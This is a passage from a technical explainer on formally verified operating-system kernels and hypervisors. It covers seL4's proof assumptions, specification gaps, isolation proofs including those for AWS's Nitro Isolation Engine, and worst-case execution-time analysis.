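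The proofs assume that the boot code, the assembly code and the management of caches are correct, so errors in them can affect verified configurations. Version 16.0.0, released on 22 July 2026, fixed a kernel crash on 32-bit Arm. A program with enough capabilities could map a page, remove the page table behind it, and then request cache maintenance on that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, and the operation crashed the system. A correctness proof would normally expose a missing check, but this proof assumed that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. The same release fixed the code that switches between threads in hypervisor mode on Arm, which the proofs also assume is correct. The error allowed one thread to overwrite a register value belonging to another.

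After that release, the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that version 17.0.0 fixed further security-relevant issues, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, no functional correctness defect has appeared in the verified code since 2009, while small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code, including boot code and assumptions about hardware and compilers. The Foundation is judging its own product, but seL4 has been in use for over a decade, and the July bugs are consistent with its claim.

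### CertiKOS, Hyperkernel and kernels in Verus

CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University with about 6,500 lines of C and assembly, has a functional correctness proof that covers running on several cores. To make the proof manageable, its developers divided the kernel into layers and verified them in the proof assistant Coq. Each layer has its own specification, and its proof uses only the specification of the layer below.

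On the eight-page machine, a lower layer might provide a lock that only one core can hold at a time. The proof of that layer has to consider every way two cores can compete for the lock. In the next layer, `map` acquires the lock, changes the table and releases the lock. No other core can access the table in between, so this layer's specification can treat the whole call as a single step, and the layers above never have to consider a half-changed table.

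Brun and colleagues point out that CertiKOS performs worse on many cores than kernels designed for them, because cores spend time waiting for locks. They also note that its security proof applies only to an earlier, single-threaded version with communication between processes disabled.

Hyperkernel, from the University of Washington, uses an SMT solver for the proof. Its developers started from xv6, a small teaching kernel, and redesigned the interface so that each of its 50 system calls and other entry points finishes within a fixed number of steps. A tool can then expand a whole call into one formula, which the solver checks against the specification. The developers write the specification and the invariants, but no proof steps.

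This restriction changes what the calls can do. When a program opens a file in Unix, the kernel searches the program's table of open files for the lowest free number and assigns it. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the number, and the kernel only checks that it is free. Likewise, the caller of `map` names the slot. The restriction also rules out a single call that withdraws every copy of a right, however many there are. Hyperkernel also does without recursion and runs on only one core. However, its developers proved theorems about the specification itself, including security properties, which CertiKOS has only for the earlier version.

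Verus shares features with both of these approaches, because it relies on a solver but allows unbounded loops. Atmosphere is a microkernel written in about 6,000 lines of Rust, and its developers used Verus to prove its functional correctness. It runs on several cores, but a single lock allows only one core into the kernel at a time. The lock removes most of the difficulty of concurrent proofs, though a core must wait whenever another is in the kernel.

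Brun and colleagues planned a different solution for NrOS, a larger Rust kernel that also includes a file system. Each group of cores keeps its own copy of the kernel's data structures, and a shared log records every change so that all copies apply the same changes in the same order. An earlier proof had shown that data structures copied this way behave like a single copy that handles one operation at a time, so the team could verify much of the kernel as ordinary sequential code. By 2023, they had ported that proof to Verus and verified a page table, but verification of the rest of the kernel was still only planned. Kernels verified with Verus also rely on the correctness of the Rust compiler and the solver, whereas seL4's machine code has been checked separately on two architectures.

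### Correct code for a bad specification

None of these methods can check whether the specification is the right one. Suppose its author forgets ownership, so that the rule for `map` accepts any page from 0 to 7, and a programmer implements exactly this rule. The relation R and the proof stay the same, because the proof relies only on the facts that the code and the specification accept the same calls and that slots run from 0 to 3. Then A calls `map(A, 0, 5)`. The specification adds (A, 0, 5) to the set, the code writes 5 to position 0, and R holds. The kernel is functionally correct even though guest A can read page 5, which belongs to B.

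To find the mistake, someone has to state a property that the specification should have and try to prove it. Here, the property is that every triple for A has a page from 0 to 3. The call above violates it from the empty starting state, so the proof fails at once. The seL4 team proved separate theorems about integrity and confidentiality in this way, and the refinement proof helps show that such results also hold for the code.

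No complete list of such properties exists. Heiser notes that people's expectations of a kernel are informal, so nobody can prove that a specification meets all of them. The seL4 developers therefore also test verified code to see whether the calls behave as the developers intended when they wrote the specification.

A specification can also be correct but too weak. seL4's abstract scheduler may choose the idle thread even when other threads are ready, so a kernel that always idled would satisfy that part of the abstract specification. The executable specification, which the C code also refines, rules this out by requiring the scheduler to choose threads by priority. The abstract specification alone does not guarantee that a given thread will ever run.

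Brun and colleagues find another gap in all five verified systems they compared. The specifications describe what the kernel does to its own data, but an application developer needs to know how the kernel's actions affect the application. For `map`, the developer would need to know that a value written to a mapped page is still there when the guest reads it again. The guest's own code decides which pages to map and where, so if that code has a mistake, the value may not be there even if the kernel handles every call correctly.

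### Drivers, file systems and Linux

These proofs don't cover most of the code in an ordinary operating system. Of the five systems Brun and colleagues compared, none had a verified network stack or verified system libraries, and only Hyperkernel had even part of a file system.

Size is one reason. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, compared with 10,000 to 12,000 for seL4 today. Heiser cites research showing that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If a kernel's specification were a thousand times as long as seL4's, the proof would take a million times the effort. Dividing the kernel into k independent modules of equal size could at best reduce the effort to 1/k of that.

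A kernel is hard to divide in this way because its parts share memory. Klein and colleagues had to show that no pointer operation in the kernel damages the scheduler's queues. In Linux, drivers, file systems and network code all run with full privilege, so a similar proof would have to account for all of them. Linux also calls its drivers and file systems through function pointers, which the C subset used for seL4 does not allow.

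Proving a driver correct also requires a precise model of its device. For a network controller, the model must describe how the controller reacts to each register write, and a new controller needs a new model. Microkernels avoid this by running drivers as ordinary processes. The kernel proof then treats a driver like any other untrusted program, but it must assume that devices using DMA do not overwrite the kernel.

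Researchers have verified file systems separately, but those proofs are hard to combine with a verified kernel. Brun and colleagues report that the specifications, and sometimes the programming interfaces, are incompatible. The 2026 xv6 proof is an exception because its single theorem covers both the kernel and its file system.

LionsOS, an operating system for embedded devices that runs on seL4, takes a more gradual approach. Its developers split drivers and services into small processes, most of them under 500 lines of code. Their driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Because seL4 enforces the interfaces between processes, the developers can verify each process separately with automated tools, and Heiser expects them to finish in 2027. For devices without a new driver, LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual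 machine. Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices because it depends on a lot of unverified code.

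## Isolation between processes and between virtual machines

Isolation between processes on a microkernel, or between virtual machines on a hypervisor, means that they can neither change each other's private state (integrity) nor learn it (confidentiality). Functional correctness does not guarantee either property, as the specification of `map` without an ownership rule showed. Researchers therefore usually prove both properties of the specification and then show that they also hold for the code.

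### Integrity

On the eight-page machine, guest B's private state consists of B's page table and the contents of pages 4 to 7. Integrity requires that nothing A does changes any of it. If a(s) is the state that the machine reaches from state s by step a, the condition is:

for every reachable state s and every step a by guest A: private_B(a(s)) = private_B(s)

A step may be a kernel call or an ordinary write to memory. The condition covers only reachable states because it is false in a state where A's table already contains page 5. A could then overwrite B's data without calling the kernel. The invariant that A's table contains only pages 0 to 3 rules out such states.

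That invariant alone does not protect B's data. Suppose `map` fills a page with zeros before mapping it, to remove old data, and the programmer puts this step before the ownership check. The call `map(A, 0, 5)` then erases page 5, fails the ownership check, and returns "refused". Both tables are still correct, but B has lost its data. Integrity is a safety property, so a record of this one run is enough to show the violation. The call reveals nothing to A, since it returns "refused" whatever page 5 contained.

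### Confidentiality

For confidentiality, we first have to say what A can observe. Let s ~ t mean that states s and t look the same to A: A's table, the contents of pages 0 to 3 and the answers A has received are identical in both. Everything else may differ. Noninterference then follows from a condition on single steps:

for all reachable states s and t and every step a: if s ~ t, then a(s) ~ a(t)

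By induction, two runs that look the same to A at the start still look the same to A after any sequence of steps. A therefore gets no information about the parts that differ.

The condition compares the same step in both runs. But B's program can read B's secrets and act on them, so B may take different steps in the two runs. The proof must therefore also show that B's steps leave A's view unchanged, which is the integrity condition with the guests swapped. (The definition ignores how long B keeps A waiting. Leaks through time need a definition of their own.)

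Now suppose a programmer makes the error messages of `map` more helpful. If a guest asks for a page it doesn't own, the kernel answers "refused, in use" when the owner has mapped the page and "refused" when the owner has not. A calls `map(A, 0, 6)` in two runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's slot 0 before the call | page 6 | empty |
| A's view before the call | same as in run 2 | same as in run 1 |
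| Answer to A | "refused, in use" | "refused" |
| Change to B's private state | none | none |

The call preserves integrity because it changes nothing, but it violates confidentiality because its answers differ between the two runs, and A can use them to find out which pages B has mapped. Examining either run alone would not reveal the violation.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* uses a small example to show how a program can leak a secret without copying it. Two machines start with the same value in a public register, which an observer can read, but different values in a private register. A program then sets the public register to 1 only if the private register has a certain value. Afterwards the public registers differ, so the observer can infer something about the private ones.

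### Permitted flows

Few useful systems satisfy the step condition in this strict form, because isolated programs still have to communicate. Suppose the eight-page machine has a call `send(value)` that lets B pass a number to A. In one run B sends 17, and in another, where page 6 has different contents, B sends 42. The two states look the same to A before the call and different after it, so the condition fails even though the kernel has done what it should.

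A deliberate release of this kind is called declassification. The theorem can allow for it with an additional assumption:

if s ~ t, and step a releases the same values from s and from t, then a(s) ~ a(t)

The runs with 17 and 42 no longer count as a violation. But if B sends 17 in two runs that differ only in page 7, A's view must still be the same in both. A kernel that copied a byte of page 7 along with the message would violate this requirement.

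The list of permitted releases is part of the specification, and a list that permits too much can make the theorem worthless. If it included all of B's memory, every kernel would satisfy the condition. The theorem also doesn't limit what B sends through a permitted channel. An attacker who takes over B's program can use that channel to send B's encryption keys to A, and the kernel proof remains valid.

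Hypervisors can't avoid releasing some information about a guest. When a guest asks to switch on another virtual processor, for example, the request has to reach the software that schedules processors.

### Choices that a specification leaves open

Refinement preserves integrity because the specification allows every run of the code. But it can break confidentiality, which depends on how runs compare with each other. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that always outputs a secret bit, which refines a specification that allows either bit as output.

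A kernel can accidentally leak information between guests even when its code provably meets a specification that counts as secure. Suppose guest A calls `place(page)`, and the specification says that the kernel may put the page into any empty slot of the caller's table and must return the slot's number. If A's slots 1 and 3 are empty, the possible answers are 1 and 3, whatever guest B has done. The specification is therefore secure under a definition of confidentiality that considers only the set of possible answers. But suppose the code takes the slot number from a list that both guests' calls rearrange. It might return 1 if B has recently made a call and 3 if B has not. Both answers are allowed, so the functional correctness proof succeeds, but A can tell from the slot number whether B has been active.

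The specification's author can remove the choice, for instance by requiring the lowest empty slot. A more general solution is the two-run definition of noninterference, which the original specification of `place` fails because it allows both 1 and 3 from a single state. If a specification passes, every implementation that refines it also passes, because refinement can only remove outcomes. The specification may still leave open choices that A cannot observe.

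### What seL4's theorems require of a system

seL4 has proofs of integrity and confidentiality for three of the configurations in the earlier table. There is also a proof of availability, the property that one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources.

The theorems hold only if the system is set up correctly. The kernel enforces an access policy but does not check that it is the one the designer wanted. The seL4 Foundation gives the example that isolated components must not have write access to each other. If a designer gives process A a capability to write to process B's memory, the kernel will let A use it, and the integrity theorem does not cover that case.

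According to the Foundation, confidentiality holds only between the security domains of seL4's domain scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. A domain is a group of threads, and the scheduler gives each domain the processor in fixed turns. Within a domain, threads run by priority, so whether thread A gets to run can depend on whether a higher-priority thread B is busy, which could leak information about B to A. Programs whose data must stay secret from each other therefore belong in different domains.

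Designers can also make mistakes when they set up hundreds of capabilities by hand. For some configurations, the seL4 project therefore offers capDL, a language in which developers describe who may access what. A verified program then sets up the system at boot so that it provably matches this description.

In *seL4*, Heiser shows a design in which several untrusted components can communicate with one trusted component but not with each other. The kernel guarantees that all their messages go through the trusted component, which could act as a firewall. The firewall's code needs a separate proof that it filters the messages correctly.

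Availability in seL4 depends on an unusual way of managing memory. After startup, the kernel has no memory reserve for creating new objects, so a process that wants a new thread or page table has to supply the memory from its own share. A process that creates thousands of threads therefore cannot exhaust the memory of the kernel or of another process.

The Foundation reports that no integrity defect has appeared in the verified code since the integrity proofs were finished. Like the functional correctness proofs, the integrity proofs cover only a single processor core.

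### A verified core inside Linux's KVM

Cloud servers have dozens of processor cores, and their hypervisors are often much larger than seL4. KVM, for instance, is part of the Linux kernel. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split KVM into a small core and a set of untrusted services, and proved security properties of the entire hypervisor by verifying only the core. They call this method microverification and the resulting system SeKVM.

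This works because only the core controls access to the virtual machines' memory and registers. The rest of Linux has to call the core whenever it needs a change. The proof makes no assumption about which calls Linux makes or in what order, so a bug in a Linux driver cannot expose a virtual machine's memory. But Linux still schedules the virtual machines, and a compromised Linux could never run one of them. SeKVM's theorems cover confidentiality and integrity, so they don't rule this out.

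Because the core runs on several processors at once, Li and colleagues divided its proof into layers, as the developers of CertiKOS did. A layer's simplified specification can hide details through which the code leaks confidential information, so they introduced "security-preserving layers", which do not hide such leaks. Noninterference proved for the top layer then also holds for the implementation.

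They handle permitted flows with what they call data oracles instead of the additional assumption described above. When a guest releases data on purpose, the model replaces the data with values from an outside source that is the same in both runs. The deliberate release then causes no difference between the runs, so any remaining difference is a leak.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture builds a similar division of labour into the processor to protect virtual machines called realms. The ordinary hypervisor still allocates memory and schedules the realms, but the hardware prevents it from reading their memory. A small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, handles the hypervisor's requests and controls the realms' page tables. In 2022, members of the Columbia University group behind SeKVM and engineers at Arm published a machine-checked security proof for a prototype of this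 firmware. The proof covered concurrent execution on several cores. In 2023, Arm engineers described using a proof assistant for the monitor's specification and bounded model checking for a prototype of its code, so the evidence about the code is weaker than a refinement proof.

### The split in Amazon's hypervisor

SeKVM and the 2022 Arm proof involved research prototypes, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put a verified isolation component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, into commercial use. AWS announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 with its Graviton5 processor.

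The Nitro Hypervisor had isolated AWS's customers from each other since 2017, but AWS had not designed it for verification, and it also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features. AWS therefore moved the isolation logic into a new, much smaller component. Amazon Science calls this component a separation kernel, a term John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal component that divides a system into isolated compartments. A separation kernel enforces isolation but does not decide what to isolate or when each compartment runs.

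The Nitro Hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources, moves guests between servers and schedules them, but it now runs with reduced privileges. For any operation that touches a guest's state, it must send a request to the Isolation Engine, which checks the request before carrying it out.

The engine controls guests mainly through the stage-two page table (Mulligan, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, 2025). A guest's operating system uses page tables to translate its programs' addresses into what it treats as physical addresses. The processor then translates these again, using the stage-two table, to find the real location in memory. The guest cannot change the stage-two table, so it can reach only the memory listed there. The page tables of the eight-page machine play the same role.

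In the eight-page machine, A could make requests only on its own behalf, but the Nitro Hypervisor can make requests about any guest. The engine has to keep guests isolated even if an attacker controls the hypervisor. If the hypervisor tries to map page 5 for A while B is using it, the engine must reject the request. If B has shut down, the request is legitimate, but page 5 may still contain B's data.

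The step condition requires the engine to clear page 5 before giving it to A. Two states that differ only in the contents of page 5 look the same to A before it receives the page. If the engine hands over the page unchanged, A can see its contents, so the states look different and the condition fails. If the engine first fills the page with zeros, the states still look the same. Amazon Science gives this requirement, that the engine always erases guest memory before reuse, as an example of what the confidentiality and integrity theorems cover.

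### From Rust code to a security theorem

AWS wrote the engine in a subset of Rust called μRust, which leaves out traits, which let different types share an interface, and dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses at run time which function to call. The team defined the meaning of each μRust construct in the logic of Isabelle, the proof assistant also used for seL4. This lets people use Isabelle to prove properties of μRust programs.

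Each function has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition, written in separation logic. In this logic, P ∗ R means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, one satisfying P and the other satisfying R. If running a function on memory that satisfies P produces memory that satisfies Q, then running it on memory that satisfies P ∗ R produces memory that satisfies Q ∗ R, for any R. The function therefore doesn't change any memory that its contract doesn't mention.

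For the call `map(A, 2, 3)`, the contract can specify that slot 2 of A's table contains some value before the call and 3 after it. The other slots and B's table belong to R, so nobody has to prove separately that they are unchanged. The seL4 proof, by contrast, included an explicit invariant that kernel objects do not overlap.

The contracts for the real engine are much longer. Amazon Science shows one for a virtual processor that requests to be switched on. A processor must already be on to make a request, so the engine returns the error code `AlreadyOn` and changes nothing else. The formal version is complicated because it has to include the results of several other checks that the engine performs first.

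To prove a contract, the team works backwards from the desired result to the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the code is sure to achieve that result. For the expression `x + y`, the weakest precondition is that the sum does not overflow. The team then proves in Isabelle that the contract's precondition implies this condition. The contracts require total correctness, meaning that every call must finish in a permitted state. As with seL4, this implies memory safety and freedom from runtime errors.

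The security proofs use a more abstract specification in which each call to the engine is a single step. A refinement proof connects this specification to the separation-logic contracts. The integrity theorem is that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of any other. The confidentiality theorem has the form of the step condition with permitted flows. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the verification at a theorem-proving conference in 2026, describe their definition of the observer as "expansive", but the strength of the theorem depends on exactly what the observer can see and which flows are permitted.

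Graviton5 has 192 cores, so calls to the engine can overlap. Mulligan reports separate proofs for the locks and barriers that coordinate these calls, written in Verus and in Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs. One is the ticket lock, which gives each waiting core a number and lets the cores in one at a time in that order. In *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, Parno (2026) also lists key components of the engine among the code verified with Verus.

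### From "all operations" to the core lifecycle

AWS has narrowed its description of what the proof covers. In the December 2025 announcement, Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", including creating virtual machines, mapping memory and handling aborts (exceptions that the processor raises when a memory access fails). The models and proofs then had about 260,000 lines.

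By June 2026, they had grown by about a quarter, to 330,000 lines. But Saidi wrote that the verification covered the hypercalls for the core lifecycle of a virtual machine, meaning those that start it, run it and shut it down. (A hypercall is a call to the privileged layer below an operating system, much as a kernel call is a call to the operating system.) Chong and colleagues still use the phrase "all operations", yet they also give the most detailed list of what is covered:

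- the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines
- power management for guests, such as switching virtual processors on
- various utility hypercalls
- some of the handling of aborts

They list the virtual interrupt controller and the management of PCI devices, which include network cards and accelerators, as future work. The December announcement listed abort handling without any such restriction. The proofs' coverage probably did not shrink while they grew by 70,000 lines, so most likely the early wording was too broad, or "all" meant all the operations in the model at the time. The later, more specific statements are more reliable.

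The gap matters because isolation depends on every operation that can change the relevant state. Suppose the eight-page machine has a verified `map` and an unverified call `attach`, which gives a guest access to a device. If a bug in `attach` writes page 5 into A's table, A can read B's data, even though `map` still meets its contract. The proof of `map` assumes that every call preserves the invariant, and `attach` breaks it. Saidi therefore limits the isolation guarantee to sequences of events that the verification covers. For the rest of the engine, AWS relies on its usual engineering methods, including randomised tests of stated properties and the bounded model checker Kani.

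The proof also applies only where the engine runs. At its release, the engine ran only on instances with Graviton5, a general-purpose processor. An AI workload on an AWS server with a different host processor still runs on the Nitro System, but without the verified engine.

### Assumptions and outside review

Saidi says the proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The theorem also depends on the team's models of Rust and the Graviton5 processor. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, the team generated executable code from its specifications and used it to test conformance. Such tests can reveal mistakes in a model but cannot rule them out.

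AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design rule to prevent leaks through shared caches, under which customers' instances never share the processor's level-one and level-two caches.

Outsiders can already examine some of the work. AWS has published AutoCorrode, the Isabelle library that contains μRust and the proof automation. PLDI (2026), a programming languages conference, announced a tutorial where attendees could work on real examples from the project. But in June 2026, Saidi said only that AWS was planning to give independent reviewers access to the engine's source code and proofs.

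*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group under independent validation. AWS announced the engine two years after that review, so the review provides no evidence about these proofs. For the engine itself, the overview lists a white paper by AWS, which is open for public review.

If AWS does release the files, rerunning the proof should be easy. Amazon Science reports that Isabelle checked a 250,000-line version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Reviewers would spend most of their time on the parts that Isabelle cannot check, such as the definition of the observer, the list of permitted flows and the model of the processor.

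## Bounds on execution time and guarantees of progress

A proof about a kernel's timing can establish that a call finishes, that it finishes within a stated bound, or that every task waiting for the processor eventually gets it. These are separate claims. A call that deletes a list of any length always finishes, but no fixed number of cycles is enough for every list. Even when each call to `map` takes at most 200 cycles, guest B may wait forever if the kernel chooses guest A whenever both are ready.

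Software that controls a car or an aircraft needs the bound, since a correct command can arrive too late to be of use.

### Calculating a worst-case execution time

The worst-case execution time (WCET) of a piece of code is an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. Analysts calculate it from the machine code, because the compiler may have rearranged the source. Suppose the kernel of the eight-page machine removes a page from a guest's table with this loop, where `flush` makes the processor discard its own copy of the entry:

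```
for (i = 0; i < 4; i++)
    if (table[i] == page) {
        table[i] = EMPTY;
        flush(i);
    }
```

A tool first divides the code into basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that always run from beginning to end, and records which block can follow which in a control-flow graph. Next, each loop needs a bound on its number of passes, here 4. A model of the processor is then used to calculate an execution time for each block, based on instruction times and on what the caches may contain.

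The last step is to find how often each block can run. If c is the cost of a block and x is the number of times it runs, the tool maximises the sum of c × x over all blocks, subject to these constraints:

- x(start) = 1
- x(check) = x(start) + x(next)
- x(check) = x(compare) + x(return)
- x(next) = x(compare)
- x(clear) ≤ x(compare)
- x(compare) ≤ 4

All but the last follow from the graph, since the program must leave a block as often as it enters it. The last is the loop bound, without which the sum could grow forever. With some invented costs, the solution is:

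| Block | Cost in cycles | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| start: set i to 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| check: is i less than 4? | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| compare: does the slot hold the page? | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| clear: empty the slot and flush | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| next: add 1 to i | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| return | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Sum | | | 249 |

An integer linear programming solver finds this maximum without listing every path. The loop has 16 paths, but with 32 slots it would have over four billion.

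The 249-cycle path clears all four slots. If the kernel never maps the same page twice in one table, that path is infeasible, and the extra constraint x(clear) ≤ 1 lowers the bound to 129 cycles. The lower bound is safe only if the kernel preserves that invariant, so the invariant needs a proof.

### The bounds for seL4

In *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011), Blackham, Shi and colleagues applied this method to seL4 on an 800 MHz Arm Cortex-A8. They describe their work as the first full analysis of interrupt response times for a kernel with virtual memory and memory protection. The kernel's machine code had 2,384 basic blocks. The tool made a separate copy of each function for every place that calls it, because the time a function takes depends on what its caller left in the cache. This produced about 400,000 blocks, and the solver needed about four hours.

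Blackham and colleagues simplified the hardware by switching off branch prediction and the level-two cache. They manually set the bounds of all 56 loops and excluded some infeasible paths. They analysed a modified kernel whose changes nobody had yet verified.

*High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS* (Sewell, Kam and Heiser, 2017) replaced the manual work with proofs and analysed a verified version of the kernel. For short loops, its tools write out every pass and use an SMT solver to check whether another is possible. For longer loops, they use induction. In one example, a register starts at a multiple of 4 below 256 and grows by 4 on each pass until it equals 256, so the loop runs at most 64 times.

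Some bounds depend on facts that the machine code does not contain. When seL4 looks up a capability, it works through a series of tables, and each table uses up at least one bit of a 32-bit key, so the loop ends after at most 32 passes. The functional correctness proof already included this invariant, and the timing analysis could use it because the translation validation described earlier links the C code to the machine code. With 23 such assertions in the C code, Sewell and colleagues found bounds for all 69 loops that needed one, compared with 48 from the machine code alone.

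Their target was an older processor, the ARM1136, running at 532 MHz:

| Use of the kernel | Bound in cycles | Time at 532 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Static system, most complex calls forbidden | 532,000 | 1.0 ms |
| All calls allowed, no object larger than 64 KiB | 6,349,000 | 11.9 ms |

Eliminating infeasible paths cut the first figure, initially 1,193,000 cycles, by more than half. The second figure is less certain because it is based on the assumption that three operations that cancel messages can stop for a waiting interrupt, which the verified kernel could not yet do. Both figures also rely on an unproved model of the processor.

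### The loss and revival of the analysis

These bounds no longer apply to the current kernel. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit et al., 2026) reports that Arm stopped publishing instruction latencies when it introduced out-of-order processors, even for its simpler in-order ones. Without those numbers, nobody could safely bound a block's execution time. Arm later resumed publishing them for in-order processors, but by then nobody maintained the analysis tool and seL4 had changed substantially.

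RISC-V offers a way around this problem because some of its processors have open designs. In March 2026, Heiser wrote in *seL4* that his group had re-established the analysis for such cores. In the July paper, which he co-wrote, Sillitoe and colleagues are more cautious. They can now run the whole calculation on the mixed-criticality version of the kernel in about three hours, and it gives a WCET of about 21 million cycles. But they assumed that every instruction that doesn't access memory takes 3 cycles and that every loop runs 10 times, and they call the result no more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. It could even be too low, since some loops in the 2017 kernel could run thousands of times, so the revived method has not yet produced a new guarantee.

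To get real latencies, the team is studying CVA6, an open 64-bit core. They run each of its execution units on random inputs in a simulator and record the longest delay. They then use a model checker to try to prove that the unit never takes longer. If the checker finds a counterexample, they raise the bound or correct the assumptions about the inputs. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027.

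A few loops have no fixed bound because they go through queues or tables whose size depends on the system. For these, the worst-case execution time (WCET) must be a formula that includes the size, or the kernel will need more points where it can stop for an interrupt.

### Processors that defeat the method

On an in-order processor, analysts can usually assume a cache miss when they can't tell whether a memory access will hit the cache. On an out-of-order processor, which starts instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, this assumption can give a bound on execution time that is too low.

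Suppose instructions B and C each use the divider for 3 cycles. B waits for a value from memory, C is ready at cycle 2, and a 10-cycle calculation depends on C's result. If the value is in the cache, B takes the divider at cycle 1, C has to wait until cycle 4, and the program finishes at cycle 17. If the cache misses and the value arrives at cycle 10, C gets the divider first and the program finishes at cycle 15, two cycles earlier than with the cache hit. A safe analysis would have to follow both cases at every uncertain access, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

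When cores share a cache, a program on another core can evict data at any moment and compete for access to memory, so the execution time of a block of code depends on code outside the analysis. The new seL4 analysis covers only a single in-order core. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors*, by Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues, still describes timing verification as very challenging and reviews the guidance that American and European aviation authorities have issued for multi-core systems.

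An execution-time bound cannot be calculated for an accelerator whose vendor does not disclose its timing, because the time each block takes is unknown. The driver can set a timeout and report an error when it expires. This limits how long the application waits, but not how long the accelerator takes to produce a result.

Engineers can still measure such hardware, but the longest time they observe is only a lower limit on the true worst case. Blackham and colleagues created the worst cases they had found and timed them on the real processor:

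| Entry to the kernel | Calculated bound | Longest measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Any system call | 1,634.8 µs | 305.2 µs |
| Only calls needed in a closed system | 387.4 µs | 46.4 µs |
| Interrupt | 104.7 µs | 13.1 µs |

If the model is right, the true maximum for an interrupt is between 13.1 and 104.7 µs. Much of the uncertainty comes from the cache, which replaces old data at random, so to be safe the analysis had to treat the 32 KiB cache as if it were 8 KiB. Trustworthy Systems' *WCET* reports a gap of about a factor of four on the ARM11 and suggests that the true value is much closer to the measured one, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

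Measurements can therefore show how pessimistic a bound may be and refute one that is too low, but they can't establish a bound. Blackham and colleagues report that later work disproved measurement-based upper bounds for RTLinux, a real-time version of Linux.

### From a bound to a deadline

A task's response time also includes the time it spends waiting for other tasks. Heiser gives the example of a control task that runs every 100 ms and needs 20 ms of processor time. A network driver has to interrupt it, or the system might lose packets. The kernel allows the driver at most 2 µs in every 10 µs.

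If R is the response time of the control task in microseconds, the driver can run in at most ⌈R/10⌉ periods during that time, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Ignoring the kernel's own time, this gives:

R = 20,000 + ⌈R/10⌉ × 2

R appears on both sides because a longer response time allows more interruptions. Starting with R = 20,000 and substituting each result into the right-hand side gives 24,000, then 24,800, 24,960, 24,992 and 25,000. Substituting 25,000 gives 25,000 again, so the control task finishes within 25 ms, well before its next run. With several higher-priority tasks, the equation has one interruption term for each.

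This result holds even if the driver's code is incorrect, because the kernel enforces the 2 µs limit. This enforcement is a feature of the mixed-criticality version of seL4, whose functional correctness proof so far covers only RISC-V.

The equation adds the kernel's WCET as a delay. When the control task becomes ready, the kernel may be in the middle of a call for a less important task, and it doesn't stop at once. The response time rises to 26.25 ms with the 2017 bound of 1.0 ms for a static system, and to 39.9 ms with the bound of 11.9 ms for all calls.

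Switching to the driver and back also takes time. If this adds 1 µs to the driver's 2 µs at each interruption, the control task needs up to 28.6 ms. If it adds 8 µs, the driver and the kernel use all 10 µs of every period, and the equation has no solution. The 2011 bound for a single interrupt was 104.7 µs, so nobody could have guaranteed this schedule on that processor. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* lists a general framework for deadline calculations as future work.

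### Machine-checked proofs about schedulers

Response-time equations can themselves be wrong. *PROSA*, the 2016 paper that introduced the Prosa library of machine-checked scheduling proofs, points to "an alarming number of errata" in the field. In the best-known case, the original response-time analysis for the CAN bus, a network used in cars, was unsound. The library's definitions and proofs are written for the proof assistant Rocq. Like the calculation above, its theorems show that if jobs arrive no faster than a given rate and run no longer than a given time, each finishes within the calculated bound.

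Prosa's theorems are about an abstract scheduler, and a real one may behave differently. *RefinedProsa* (Bedarkar, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in ROS2, widely used software for robots. Two published analyses claimed response-time bounds for its multithreaded scheduler, but other researchers found tasks that never ran. The analyses had not accurately modelled how ROS2 assembles its set of waiting tasks.

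An earlier project, ProKOS, had connected Prosa to the scheduler of RT-CertiKOS, a real-time version of CertiKOS. That scheduler runs at regular timer interrupts, and the proof measures time in the intervals between them. The proof assumes that the scheduler's own running time fits into a fraction of each interval and doesn't count it separately.

Bedarkar and colleagues removed this simplification for Rössl, a small scheduler in C that resembles the default one in ROS2. Rössl checks for new jobs, picks the one with the highest priority, runs it to completion, then repeats. They marked the points in the code where one action ends and the next begins, and proved that the actions always occur in a permitted order. They used this order and a time limit for each action to derive a response-time bound that includes the scheduler's own work, even when many jobs arrive at once.

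The time limits and the times at which the actions occur are assumptions of the theorem. The result covers real C code, but someone still has to supply a WCET for each action, by the method described above or by measurement.

### Why kernel proofs often omit liveness

A response-time bound guarantees progress for one set of tasks with known limits. Kernel proofs rarely include a general theorem that every waiting task eventually runs, and for many kernels such a theorem would be false. By design, the version of seL4 that Blackham and colleagues analysed always runs the ready thread with the highest priority, so if that thread never waits, threads with lower priority never run.

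Liveness also depends on things outside the kernel, so a proof that a disk read eventually returns must assume that the disk eventually responds. On several cores, a call may wait for a lock, so its proof must show that every other core that takes the lock eventually releases it, and that no core waits forever while others keep taking it. Safety proofs need none of this, which is one reason a theorem such as the one for xv6 covers only safety.

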